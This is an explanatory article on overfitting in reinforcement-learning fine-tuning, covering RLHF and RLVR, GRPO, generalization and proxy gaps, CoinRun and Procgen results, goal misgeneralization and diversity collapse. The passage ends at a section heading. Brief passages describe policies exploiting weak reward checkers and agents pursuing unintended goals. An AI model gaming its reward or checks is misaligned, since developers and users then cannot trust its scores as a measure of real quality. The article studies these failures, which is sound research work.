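# Overfitting to a fixed reward and a fixed training set in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

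## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and what overfitting means in it

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning further trains an AI model that has already learned from a large body of data. The model produces outputs, a reward function gives each output a numerical score, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to make chatbots follow instructions, improve language models at mathematics and programming, match generated images more closely to their descriptions, and train agents that act over many steps. In each case they optimize one reward function on one finite set of inputs. Overfitting here means that the score on those inputs rises more than the quality of the outputs people later get from the model.

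The model being trained is the *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each input. It starts as a copy of the *base model*, which may already have gone through supervised training on example answers. A *prompt* is one input, such as a maths problem, a description of an image or an agent's task. A *rollout* is one output that the policy samples for a prompt. For an agent, a rollout is the whole episode, including its actions and the environment's responses.

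### The training loop

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. The current policy generates one or more rollouts for each prompt. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so two rollouts for the same prompt usually differ.
3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. The optimizer changes the policy's weights. Rollouts that scored better than expected become more probable, and those that scored worse become less so.
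5. The changed policy goes on to the next batch. After the last prompt in the set, the program shuffles the prompts and starts over. One full pass is an *epoch*.

The score in step 3 is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for what the designers want and seldom matches it exactly. Two sources of proxy reward are the most common in language-model training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict human or AI judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on these rankings so that the difference between two outputs' scores gives the log odds that a labeler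 prefers one to the other. A one-point difference means a predicted chance of about 73% that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring output. The team then trained the policy against the reward model, with no person scoring the new outputs. They added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. Training ran for 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt was used about eight times.

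Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of language models. One of its training sets was GSM8K, which has 7,473 school-level word problems for training. The checker extracts the last number in the model's answer and compares it with the known solution. A match earns a reward of 10, and anything else earns 0. In trial runs of about 100,000 episodes, the policy saw each problem roughly 13 times. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert treats RLHF and RLVR as a single loop with different reward sources, and most of what follows applies to both.

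### From scores to updates

Step 4 needs a standard of comparison. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind both InstructGPT and Tulu 3, trains a second network to predict the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network: it samples a group of *G* rollouts for one prompt and compares each with the group's average. The *advantage* of rollout *i* is

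$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation within the group. Suppose the policy tries a problem eight times and two attempts earn a reward of 1, the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. In the DeepSeekMath training run, the group size was 64 and the training set held about 144,000 questions.

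If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal to the update. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that they also differ in how they compute the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that prompts on which the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails have a small standard deviation and therefore large advantages. With seven successes in eight, the lone failure has an advantage of −2.65, so a prompt that the policy has nearly mastered can still strongly affect the update until all eight attempts succeed.

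When the reward arrives only at the end of a rollout, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token. If a solution opens with a pointless remark and ends with the right number, training reinforces the remark along with the arithmetic. Over many varied prompts, these effects tend to cancel because the remark appears in failures as often as in successes. Over few prompts they may not cancel, which is one way a policy can overfit to its training sample.

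### Two averages and two gaps

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set out the two quantities that matter. Let *P* be the distribution from which prompts come, π the policy and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for output *y* on prompt *x*. The average reward over all prompts is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

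Nobody can compute this average, because nobody has all the prompts. Training works with the average over the *m* prompts at hand:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\,[\,r(x_i,y)\,]$$

The second formula gives an unbiased estimate of the first for a policy chosen before seeing the training prompts, but not for one trained on them. Training favors policies that score well on these *m* prompts, and some of that success will come from luck or peculiarities of the sample, so the training average tends to be too high. Generating more rollouts per prompt does not help much. Zhu and colleagues split the error in a measured training score into a part due to the limited number of prompts and a part due to the limited number of rollouts, and extra rollouts reduce only the second part.

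The *generalization gap* is the average proxy reward on the training prompts minus the average proxy reward on unseen prompts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same subtraction for agents, with training and test environments in place of prompts, and warns that a small gap does not show competence, because a policy that acts at random has a gap of zero. The gap can also widen while the policy improves. If training reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while reward on unseen prompts rises from 0.58 to 0.78, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.12, but the policy has still become much better on new problems. Harmful overfitting begins when reward on unseen prompts starts to fall.

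The *proxy gap* is the average proxy reward on unseen prompts minus the average true quality of the same outputs, measured on the same scale. Under RLVR, it is the share of outputs that pass the check minus the share that are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the only remaining way for a verifiable reward to fail is for incorrect outputs to pass, as can happen when computer code is checked with weak test cases. But a checker can also reject a right answer in an unexpected format, and then the proxy gap can be negative. To avoid such rejections, the evaluation suite of Tulu 3 tries three ways of extracting the answer to a competition problem.

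RLHF makes the proxy gap harder to measure. A reward model's scores have no natural zero (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that answers written by labelers averaged 0), so comparing them with human judgement requires a common unit, such as how often the reward model and human judges each prefer the policy's output to a fixed baseline model's. The reward model also has a generalization problem. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it learns from one collection of comparisons but must then score the outputs of a policy that optimization has changed, which causes reward-model overoptimization.

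Together the two gaps account for the whole distance between the number on the training curve and the thing the developer cares about:

training reward − generalization gap − proxy gap = wanted quality on unseen prompts

The identity holds by construction, since the reward on unseen prompts enters once with each sign and cancels. Take invented figures for two policies:

| | Training reward | Reward on unseen prompts | Wanted quality on unseen prompts | Generalization gap | Proxy gap |
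|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Policy B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

For policy A, 0.90 − 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.70. Policy B also ends at 0.70, but with different amounts subtracted. A developer watching only the training reward could not tell the two policies apart, yet they need different fixes. More training prompts might help policy A a good deal. Policy B already scores almost as well on new prompts as on old ones under the reward it trained on, so its problem is the reward itself.

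A fault in the reward can widen either the generalization gap or the proxy gap, depending on how widely the policy can exploit it. If the answer key for one training problem is wrong and the policy learns to give the listed answer, only the training reward rises, so the generalization gap grows. If the policy instead finds a trick that fools the checker on any problem, the trick also works on unseen prompts. The generalization gap then stays small and the whole effect appears in the proxy gap, so testing on new prompts with the same reward will not detect it.

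### Held-out and out-of-distribution prompts

*Held-out* prompts are unseen prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. *Out-of-distribution* prompts are unseen prompts that differ from the training prompts in kind, wording, difficulty or environment. A drop in score on held-out prompts points to overfitting to the training sample. A drop on out-of-distribution prompts combines any such overfitting with the effect of the changed conditions, and the score may rise if the new prompts are easier.

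Held-out prompts must be chosen carefully. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer had prompts in both the training and test sets. A random split could have put near-copies of one customer's request in both. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) held out 500 maths problems from the training distribution and used separate benchmarks in programming, logic and science to test transfer. A similar split is used for agents in Procgen, a suite of video games that generates each level from a numbered seed. Agents are usually trained on 200 fixed levels and tested on the full range.

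Researchers differ on what counts as in-domain. Tan and colleagues count competition problems from outside their training set as in-domain because they are mathematics, even when they are much harder than the training problems. The DeepSeekMath paper counts only two benchmarks as in-domain, and those only when the model reasons in words. Under the definition above, a change in difficulty or format is enough to make a prompt out-of-distribution. For agents, the environment can also shift. A live web service may behave differently after deployment than it did in training, even if the task is unchanged.

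### How this differs from supervised overfitting

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an answer to each prompt and raises the probability of that answer, token by token. A model that overfits has learned to reproduce the particular answers in the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the dataset contains no answers to imitate. The policy generates its own training outputs, which change as the policy does, so a second epoch repeats the prompts but uses newly generated outputs. The reward only scores each output and does not show what a better one would look like.

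This limits how much there is to memorize. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas each rollout in reinforcement learning supplies a roughly constant amount, on the order of one bit if the reward is right-or-wrong. In its example, 10,000 maths problems with 32 rollouts each supply 320,000 bits, which is small compared with the millions of adjustable numbers in even a very compact update to a model. This does not rule out memorization, because it still allows 32 bits per problem, and a three-digit answer takes only about ten.

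Reinforcement learning can also reinforce only what the policy samples, so if no attempt at a problem ever succeeds, GRPO has no success to reinforce. It can very effectively shift probability among outputs that the policy already produces occasionally. In doing so, it may favor one successful route per prompt and make the alternatives less likely, including routes that would have worked better on other prompts.

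Average reward does not register that loss, because it reflects what a single attempt achieves. *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled outputs is correct, is more sensitive to it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating *n* outputs for a problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

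$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* outputs picked from the *n* are all wrong. With three correct outputs in ten, Pass@1 is 0.30 and Pass@5 is 0.92. For large *k* the measure responds to very small probabilities: a problem that the policy solves once in 200 attempts has a Pass@1 of 0.005 and a Pass@100 of about 0.39. If fine-tuning lifts the success rate on most problems but drives that one to zero, Pass@1 goes up and Pass@100 can go down.

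## Why success on a fixed set of tasks does not determine behaviour on new ones

Reinforcement-learning researchers long tested agents on the same games they had trained them on, which gave no score on unseen levels and so no way to calculate a generalization gap. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2019) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure this gap. The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns a fixed reward for reaching a single coin at the far right. As in Procgen, each level is generated from a numbered seed, so an experimenter can train an agent on any number of levels and still have unseen ones for testing.

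They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new random level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved with a small image-processing network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
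|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network overfit substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and still noticeably at 16,000. The agents with the highest training scores did worst on new levels. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network did nearly as well on new levels as on the training ones, but the number of levels needed is specific to the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, the deeper network with an added memory solved 99.2% of its 16,000 training mazes but 87.5% of new ones.

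Cobbe and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning, using a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, both narrowed the gap between scores on training and unseen levels, though dropout narrowed it less. Scores on unseen levels also rose with data augmentation, which covered random rectangles of the screen with random colors, and with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. Combining weight decay, augmentation and batch normalization was only slightly better than using one of them, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Making the agent's behavior more random, through occasional random actions or a larger reward for entropy, helped more than any of these methods.

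Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the measurement on the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, training scores also rose once the set grew past a certain size, probably because a varied set contains easy levels where the agent learns skills it needs for the hard ones. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit.

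Another experiment imitated the older benchmarks by presenting the levels in a fixed order. In most games, agents became competent on the first several levels. When the order was random, their scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

All these agents had no pretraining and had to learn to see and move from the game alone. A language model has most of its skill before fine-tuning starts, so the level counts don't show how many maths problems it needs.

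### Hidden uncertainty at test time

Better networks and more training levels shrink the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones, as we would expect if the problem were learning from too few examples. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that reinforcement learning adds a difficulty of its own, because the best policy for the training tasks can be the wrong kind of policy for new tasks, even when both come from the same distribution.

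Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the otter enclosure. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the optimal strategy there and training will favor it. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been the better choice, as it would for any map-reading rate below 95%. With enough training zoos, the robot would learn to read maps in general and the problem would disappear.

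The map contains everything the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But the robot doesn't know how to read this particular map, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it. Ghosh and colleagues defined this situation formally. A *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of a task, consists of a set of states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states and the reward for each action. In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state.

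Let *D* be everything the agent experienced in training. Many MDPs are consistent with *D*, because they agree about the training tasks and differ about the rest. Bayesian reasoning assigns each candidate *M* a probability *P*(*M* | *D*). The *epistemic POMDP* is then an imaginary task with these rules:

1. At the start of each episode, chance picks one candidate *M* according to *P*(*M* | *D*).
2. The agent acts in *M* until the episode ends, with the transitions and rewards of *M*.
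3. The agent sees the ordinary state *s* at every step, but never sees which *M* it is in.

The full state is therefore the pair (*M*, *s*), of which the agent observes only *s*. Proposition 5.1 of the paper connects this imaginary task to the real test. If the prior probabilities over MDPs are right, then

$$J_{\text{epistemic POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\,[\,J_M(\pi)\,]$$

where *J* is the expected total reward of policy π. The right-hand side is the reward to expect at test time, given what training revealed. The proof takes a few lines, since the equation follows almost directly from the definition. Its use is that it brings in facts long known about POMDPs. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about the hidden part of the state. The best policy without memory may have to act at random. In a fully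 observed MDP, by contrast, some policy with neither memory nor randomness is always optimal, and standard algorithms look for a policy of that kind.

### The cost of repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They made classification a game in which the agent guesses a picture's label. A right guess ends the episode without a penalty. A wrong guess loses the agent one point, and it must guess again at the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. On a new picture, the agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit.

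Two simple variants did just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake. The other tried labels from most to least probable, never repeating one.

The difference in cost is easy to work out. Take a new picture for which the training data support three labels, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An agent that always repeats the likeliest label pays nothing 60% of the time and 20 points otherwise, an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 wrong guesses. Elimination costs 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels, but it can guess at random with fixed probabilities *q*. Ignoring the time limit, its average number of wrong guesses is

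$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1$$

which is smallest when each *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*. For this picture, the best probabilities are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the average cost is about 1.7.

| Strategy | Average wrong guesses, up to 20 attempts | Average wrong guesses, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the likeliest label | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Guess at random, probabilities as above | 1.7 | 0.60 |
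| Eliminate labels in order of probability | 0.5 | 0.40 |

On a training picture whose label the agent has learned, the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, and none of the three strategies incurs a penalty. Training reward therefore does not favour elimination. Adding a memory would make elimination possible, but training reward would still not favour it, because an agent that knows every training label never makes a second guess.

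Even in games with only a few actions, an action that is optimal in most of the MDPs consistent with training can do badly on average. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of these MDPs and −199 in the other 1%, while a harmless action always gives 0. Always taking the first action is optimal in 99% of the MDPs, but its average reward is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability averages −0.5. The action with the best average may even be optimal in none of the MDPs. Suppose two MDPs are equally likely, and each of two risky actions gives 1 in a different one and −2 in the other. Both risky actions average −0.5, so an agent without memory should take a safe action worth 0, although each MDP has a better one.

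The analysis also gives a reason why randomness helps in CoinRun and why its benefit is limited. When a goal's location is uncertain, a policy should spread its attempts over the possible locations, and Ghosh and colleagues show that for certain goal-seeking problems an entropy reward produces exactly the right spread. But an entropy reward adds randomness to every choice, even those where there is no uncertainty. For example, an agent might face ten left-or-right choices in a row, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. The best policy without memory picks a side at random on the first choice and then keeps to it, which reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If the policy errs 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, its success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%.

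Nobody can compute the full set of candidate MDPs for a realistic task, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It works in four steps:

1. Draw several overlapping random samples from the training levels, each standing in for one candidate MDP.
2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO.
3. Penalize each policy for departing from a combined policy, which gives every action the highest probability that any member gives it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.
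4. Use the combined policy at test time.

The penalty is based on a proof that the combined policy's expected reward is at least the members' average reward on their own samples, minus a term that grows with their disagreement. With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than ordinary PPO on unseen levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its random initial policy, and LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO by less, so averaging over several networks accounts for only part of the gain. Four samples represent the agent's uncertainty only crudely, and none of these experiments involved a language model.

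### Single answers and repeated attempts

The argument applies only when an agent can guess more than once, as the last column of the table shows. If the episode ends after one guess, the agent can do no better than name the most likely label, and elimination has no advantage. Most RLVR on maths problems allows only one guess per episode. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries again can benefit from elimination, because its first failure is evidence about the task it faces.

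Language models trained on single answers behave much like the FashionMNIST agent when they get a second chance. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined questions that such a model got wrong five turns in a row, with minimal feedback such as "try again" between turns. In nearly 70% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extra attempts raised the accuracy of a model trained on single answers only from 42.3% to 43.2%. When the same model was instead trained with extra attempts and feedback that its previous answer was wrong, it gained more from them and was also slightly more accurate on the first attempt.

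These results are consistent with the theory, but they can also be explained without it. Single-answer training has no second turn, so the models may lack practice at revising. Training had also made their answers less varied, which by itself makes repetition more likely.

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies the POMDP view to reasoning, where the uncertainty in a new problem is about which solution the reward function will accept. The paper favors meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to explore and adapt to an unfamiliar task instead of solving a known one outright. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tried this with agents that attempt the same task over several episodes, with feedback from earlier episodes included in their input. With the same training compute, these agents gained more from additional attempts, measured by Pass@k, than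 an ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong aim

In the examples so far, policies failed on new tasks because they were wrong about something, such as a map or a label. CoinRun allows a different failure, which the original test could not detect. The coin was at the far right in both the training and test levels, so getting the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. An agent that solved 98% of unseen levels might have learned either goal.

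Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by training agents on the usual levels and then placing the coin at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and went to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin, though they collected it somewhat more often than an agent that could not see coins. The team then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so its aim was not the wall either.

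This outcome is called *goal misgeneralization*. The policy keeps its abilities in the new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. A policy can also fail by losing its abilities, as happened when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the agent's images. To distinguish the two failures precisely, they compared the probability of the agent's observed path under a model of agents that seek some reward with its probability under a model of arbitrary policies that seek none. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-seeking, while one that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is impractical in large environments, where people have to judge by eye whether behavior looks purposeful.

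Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line, had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, including ones it could not use.

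The reward function was correct in all of these cases, which separates goal misgeneralization from the proxy gap. A policy that exploits a faulty reward scores well on that reward, whereas the coin-ignoring agent scores badly on the reward it was trained with. Testing with that reward exposes the fault only on levels where the two goals conflict, and held-out levels from the training distribution include too few of these, or none.

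The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a policy that plans with an internal model of the world and an estimate of reward. If the estimate is biased, a better model of the world makes the policy more effective at reaching the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour on new levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed why a small share may or may not be enough. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the goals conflict in a fraction α of training levels, a policy with the wrong goal scores at most α below the best possible average. At α = 0.01, any training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore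 end with either the right goal or the wrong one. In their maze experiments, ordinary training produced policies with the wrong goal until conflicting levels made up about 1% of the training set in one game and about 10% in two others.

Another method concentrates training on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the policy gets. A policy with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so those levels come up more often in training. In the game with cheese in the corner, the method worked when 1% of levels were conflicting, while ordinary training needed about 10%. But the method has to find such levels, and it needs a good estimate of the best achievable reward. In the game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version of the method perform worse than ordinary training.

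### Selection among policies a model already contains

Fine-tuning may only need to select among ways of responding that a language model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to observe this selection. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of the same multiple-choice science questions. One character, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and another, Bob, does the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's responses produced a model that opened with "I am Alice" about half the time and "I am Bob" the other half, then behaved as that character.

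Next they trained the model with GRPO on 480 questions, all with label A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, not on the name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. On questions outside the training set, accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the model's 65% before any of this training. Accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B instead produced the opposite pattern.

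A simple model accounts for the shift. Let the language model be a mixture of fixed policies with weights *w*ᵢ, which depend on adjustable numbers ηᵢ through the softmax function (each weight is proportional to the exponential of its η). If *r*ᵢ is the average training reward of policy *i* and *R̄* the average for the whole mixture, gradient ascent changes the numbers at the rate

$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R)$$

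Policies with less than the highest reward eventually lose all their weight. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, *r*ᵢ − *R̄* is the same, but the factor *w*ᵢ makes the one with more weight grow faster, so its lead widens. Training reward does not distinguish between tied policies, so the outcome depends on which one the model favored beforehand.

The collapse did not depend on the size of the model or on the artificial labels. In a 27-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to zero under the other. Another version replaced the labels with two question sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension. Training on reading comprehension raised accuracy on those questions from 17% to 34% and reduced accuracy on science from 36.5% to zero. In a third version, the characters had no names and differed in whether they reasoned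 in English or Chinese. Rewarding correct answers under one label again suppressed most correct answers under the other.

Barzdukas and colleagues had planted the refusals themselves. Their experiments prove that a model trained with a correct reward can do well on held-out questions and still fail completely elsewhere, but they don't measure how often this happens in models that nobody has set up to fail this way. The team also had trouble making the setting more natural in several ways at once.

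A larger version of the construction used six labels and twenty policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model converged to the one policy that answered under exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E. A policy that answered under all six labels would have earned the same training reward, but the mixture contained no such policy.

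A final version of the experiment labeled questions by year to imitate a developer who keeps retraining on recent tasks. The supervised data mixed three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, in shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. The model was first trained on questions labeled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies score equally on those questions, and the 2025 policy, which had the larger initial share, came to produce 81% of responses. Training on questions labeled 2026 then moved 96% of responses to the 2026 policy. Each round improved performance on the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero.

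## What happens when the same prompts are trained on repeatedly

In the experiments with Alice and Bob, reward training selected among a few planted policies. Something similar happens to the different ways of solving a single maths problem, and it happens again each time the problem comes up. Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts of one problem in every epoch and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantages then depend only on how many of the eight are right:

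| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none present |

At first the policy may solve the problem 5% of the time. About two in three groups of eight rollouts then contain no correct rollout, and the problem adds no reward signal to the update. When a correct rollout does appear, GRPO reinforces it strongly. As success becomes more common, later epochs yield four correct rollouts and then seven. Once all eight are correct, the signal stops. The policy's behavior on the problem can still change after that, because updates from other prompts alter the same weights.

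### Concentration on the solutions sampled most

Different correct methods for one problem earn the same reward, so they behave like the tied policies in the mixture model above: the most common one extends its lead. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace this to sampling. All correct rollouts in a group have the same advantage *A*⁺, so a method's total reinforcement depends on how often it appears among the *K* rollouts. For two correct methods with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in one update is

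$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\right] = \eta\,A^+K\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

where η is the learning rate. If the methods start at 0.30 and 0.10, eight rollouts contain on average 2.4 examples of one and 0.8 of the other. The common method therefore gets three times the reinforcement. A correct method with a probability of 0.01 appears in fewer than 8% of groups. In the rest it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability as the others gain.

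Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with three correct outputs, where they could compute every probability exactly. GRPO moved nearly all the probability to the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, chance differences in the early samples determined which one came to dominate.

Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty that spreads probability evenly over the correct rollouts to keep the other methods available. In models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised Pass@64 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, by up to 10 percentage points over GRPO, with similar Pass@1.

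### Twenty epochs on one training set

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured what repetition does over a long run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set for 20 epochs, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose together. They then separated:

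| | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on training problems | 68.69% | 77.06% |
| Pass@1 on MATH-500 | about 72% | about 72% |
| Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 on the same two benchmarks | 75.2% | 70.6% |

The harder benchmarks were MinervaMath, with 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, and OlympiadBench, with 675 olympiad problems. The generalization gap on MATH widened by about eight points between epochs 5 and 20. This overfitting wasted training but did not lower Pass@1, the share of new problems solved in a single attempt. It lowered only Pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

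Over the run, the share of training problems that the policy solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Most of the later training therefore went to problems that the policy already solved nearly every time.

### The saturation argument

If a policy solves a problem with probability *p*, its Pass@*k* on that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and a small increase in *p* raises this at the rate

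$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With *p* = 1/8 and *k* = 256, the chance that every attempt fails is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the rate at which Pass@256 rises with *p* is about 4 × 10⁻¹³. A problem with one correct rollout in eight therefore seems to have no room for improvement in Pass@256. Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in an ordinary run are *overtraining* with respect to Pass@256, because they cannot increase the number of problems the policy solves in 256 attempts but keep concentrating its probability.

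But a problem can have one success in eight rollouts even if *p* is far below 1/8. At *p* = 0.002, 1.6% of groups contain at least one success, although Pass@256 is only about 40%. Chen and colleagues account for this with a Bayesian calculation that uses a uniform prior on *p*. The expected rate of improvement in Pass@256 is 8.73 for a problem with no success in eight rollouts, 0.27 for one success and below 0.01 for two or more. Problems with no observed success account for about 97% of the total, so the argument holds in a slightly weaker form.

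Problems with no observed success include some that the policy can occasionally solve. A policy with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still fails all eight training rollouts 87% of the time.

Saturation explains why most updates cannot raise Pass@256, but not why Pass@256 falls, since training on a problem normally makes the policy better at it. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that if each prompt had its own separate policy and training followed the exact gradient, success would never fall on any prompt. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so reinforcing a common method on one problem can displace a rarer method that another problem needs.

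### Problems gained and lost

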